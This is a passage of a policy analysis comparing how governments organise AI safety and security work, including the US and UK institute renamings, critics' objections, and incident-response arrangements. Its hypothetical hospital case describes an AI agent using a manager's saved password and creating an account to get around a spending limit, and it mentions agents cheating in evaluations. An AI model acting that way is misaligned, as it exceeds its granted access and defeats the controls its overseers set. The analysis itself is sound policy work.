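Americans disagreed about the change. Carvao (2025) argued that it moved the country from long-term risk and public accountability towards innovation, speed and global competition. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, welcomed the "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". The tests did continue, as MacKenzie suggested, but the purpose officials gave for them changed in the way Carvao described.

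Some work on loss of control seems to have continued despite the phrase "demonstrable risks", which could have ended it because loss of control is hard to demonstrate before it happens. The center's current page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, includes an assessment of a Chinese model alongside research on agents that cheat in evaluations, which they can do without an attacker. Its task list is almost word for word the 2025 one, with "SI" in place of "AI", so the second renaming seems to have changed little except the vocabulary. The whole federal government has adopted that vocabulary, even though some experts find it "more aspirational than accurate", according to Terrill (2026), in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*.

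#### The International Network, December 2025

The Network's members confirmed its new name after a meeting in San Diego. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* says the change reflects a closer focus on the science of measurement, which has to keep up with the technology. Britain became the Network's coordinator, and the British AI minister said the aim was to build trust.

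The American center takes part in the Network for a different purpose, to "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). In the same announcement, from February 2026, the Network published agreed practices and open questions on automated testing. It continued this work at a later meeting in Seoul, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*.

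"Measurement" is a convenient word for the group's new name because members can't agree on "safety" or "security". They can agree on how many attempts to give a model without agreeing on why they are testing it. But someone still has to decide which risks to measure and how much risk is too much.

### What critics say the turn to security leaves out

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) makes the sharpest criticism. It argues that the British renaming removed civil society's concerns from the institute's scope, so people who suffer ordinary harm from AI lost a public body that might have listened to them and have fewer ways to challenge AI systems. The paper also counts two changes of mandate in 15 months, which make it hard for outsiders to know what the institute is responsible for.

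The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, objected to the partnership with the defence ministry's science laboratory, which it saw as a sign that the government was turning towards using frontier AI in defence and national security. AI Now argued that such systems threaten national security because of their cyber vulnerabilities. On this view, a security institute that helps the armed forces adopt AI could make the country less secure.

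Kyle replied that his department handled bias elsewhere, through work on AI assurance and the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports ways to reduce discrimination. This division of labour is reasonable up to a point, because bias often depends on how an employer or a bank uses a model, and a small institute can't study every use. The best argument for keeping freedom of speech out of the institute's remit is that many people would be uneasy about a state body judging what chatbots say about politics.

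The reply is less convincing on access to models. AISI gets some models before release, while the people who develop fairness tools generally don't. AISI could run a basic test for discrimination on those models with little extra work, even if another body decided what to do about the result.

Lutnick's announcement made no comparable division of responsibilities. He named risks to national security but did not say who would handle other risks. France has kept more of this work together under INESIA, whose missions include the reliability and performance of models as well as security.

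### Three ways to organise the work

#### Evaluation under security bodies

No G7 government has moved its AI institute into its cybersecurity agency, and a full merger has no prominent advocate. The US order of June 2026, which lets the NSA's director decide which models count as "covered", comes closest to a merger in practice. The White House invited developers to give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. By August a senior NSA official wanted access to "all" models, according to *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

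The best argument for this arrangement is that security bodies already have the secure buildings, cleared staff and secret knowledge of attackers' capabilities that dangerous tests require. They can also act on a result without asking another organisation's permission. Governments may have to work closely with developers on security anyway. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) cites a finding by the think tank RAND that developers may be unable to stop a determined state from stealing their model weights without government help.

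Secrecy is the main drawback. The White House completed the testing framework in August but did not disclose the document, the test metrics or a starting date, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026). Mingyan Liu objects in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that the NSA both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake.

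Liu would use federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors because they have staff with security clearances and don't depend on money from the developers they would assess. She would also have NIST publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner. The agencies would still make the final decision. Liu accepts that an extra assessor would add time and expense, but considers this manageable because the centres already work for the defence department.

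Her proposal would still limit the order to advanced cyber abilities. A model that deceives its users or gives dangerous medical advice would count as "covered" only if it was also good at hacking.

#### Separate institutions with defined boundaries

ANSSI and its partners supported this position in their 2025 risk analysis, and Britain comes close to it in practice. Much of the conceptual argument for it comes from Lin and colleagues, who write about research fields rather than government departments. They argue that clear definitions help funders choose what to support and let lawmakers write different rules for accidents and attacks. They also want developers to consider both safety and security throughout a system's life.

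A separate institute also has the advantage of independence. It can publish results that embarrass a security agency, and it can study the harm a model does whether or not an enemy might exploit it.

But an independent institute may have little power. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before models were released. They also warn that AISI's access to models, which depends on developers' goodwill, is now under threat. A clear boundary with the NCSC would not protect that access.

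The boundary is also harder to apply than to define. If intent decides which institution is responsible, someone has to know the intent before assigning an incident, and that is often the last thing investigators learn.

#### Joint teams on shared problems

Several governments already use joint teams, without presenting them as a general model. Britain's criminal misuse team works with the Home Office. In the United States, Raunak and Cihon (2026), one representing NIST's information technology laboratory and the other CAISI, presented work on responding to AI failures in *AI Incident Management*. INESIA is a larger, permanent version of the same idea.

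People in a joint team can start work without agreeing on definitions, because their managers have given them a problem to solve. A joint team can also help with the cycle that Lin and colleagues describe, in which a fix for one kind of flaw creates another. If the people who design a safety fix work with people whose job is to attack systems, they can find the new flaw before release.

A joint team like INESIA has the drawback of depending on institutions that may recall their staff in a crisis. Governments also tend to set up such teams for problems that both sides already care about, so bias and reliability could still be nobody's responsibility.

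### Two cases

| Arrangement | Who leads when an agent acts without an attacker | Who leads when somebody steals a model's weights |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation under a security body | The security body throughout | The security body, which already has the test results |
| Separate institutions | The cybersecurity agency until it rules out an attack, then the AI safety institute | The cybersecurity agency; the institute contributes results if its agreements allow |
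| Joint team | The cybersecurity agency on containment and the institute on diagnosis, both from the start | The cybersecurity agency, while institute staff assess what the thief can do |

#### An agent with no attacker

Suppose a hospital group lets an AI agent order its supplies. One night a spending limit blocks an urgent delivery, so the agent finds a manager's saved password, uses it to approve the order, and creates a second account to get around the limit in future. In the morning the security staff see an unknown account and a manager's login at 3 a.m. This looks like a break-in, so they will call the cybersecurity agency whether or not the country has put AI safety and AI security in one institution.

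The agency may not have a category for what it finds. *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026), a NIST presentation on incident response, used a working definition, shared with CISA's playbook, in which AI is the "victim or target", and the hospital's agent is neither. In-Q-Tel (2026), a non-profit that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, covers such cases by listing "unauthorized decisions" among unintentional AI incidents.

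Japan AISI argues that existing incident response frameworks don't deal adequately with "uncontrollable abnormal behavior" or with decisions whose reasons nobody can observe. Responders who can't tell how far a problem extends may shut down much more than they need to. A hospital, for example, might switch off every agent it has, including a harmless one that plans nurses' shifts. Japan AISI therefore wants organisations to check in advance whether they can see what an AI system is doing and contain it.

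A security body in sole charge would probably contain the agent quickly, but it might close the case after finding no intruder, while other hospitals went on using the same product. With separate institutions, the AI safety institute would investigate why the agent broke the rule only after the cybersecurity agency had ruled out an attack, which could take days. A joint team could run a copy of the agent in a test environment on the first morning, with the same limit and saved password. If the copy also broke the rule, the team would have strong evidence that the fault was in the product and could ask the developer to warn its other customers.

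Requiring developers to report incidents regardless of intent would help under any institutional arrangement. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes that developers write a "national security case" before release, explaining why the model is acceptable, and then report any event that weakens a claim in that case. If a developer had claimed that its agents never use passwords they weren't given, it would have to report the hospital incident whether or not an attacker was involved. The proposal covers threats to national security, so a similar rule for smaller incidents would need a different legal basis.

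#### Stolen weights

Now suppose intruders copy the weights of an unreleased model from its developer's servers. This is a break-in, so the cybersecurity agency should lead the response under all three arrangements. It has to find out how the intruders got in, remove them and check whether they also broke into other developers' systems.

The agency also needs to know what the thieves can now do. The best evidence is probably the AI safety institute's tests with the safeguards switched off, since the thieves can remove the safeguards too. The strongest argument for merger is that a security body that ran those tests itself would have the results immediately, while a separate institute might first need the developer's permission to share them. But a joint team could get that permission in advance, and would then be almost as fast as a merged body.

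The institute can also estimate how long the theft will matter. The AI Security Institute found that two recent open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap holds, anyone will be able to download a comparable model within months. The agency should then spend less effort on recovering the copies, which is nearly impossible, and more on getting the likely targets to fix their systems in time.

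Joint teams work best across the two cases, provided the institutions agree beforehand on who leads. That choice should depend on observable signs, such as an unauthorised account or a missing file, because nobody knows the motive at first. However, a joint team set up for incidents like these would not help applicants rejected by a biased hiring tool, because they would not call a cybersecurity agency and the team would have no reason to look for them.
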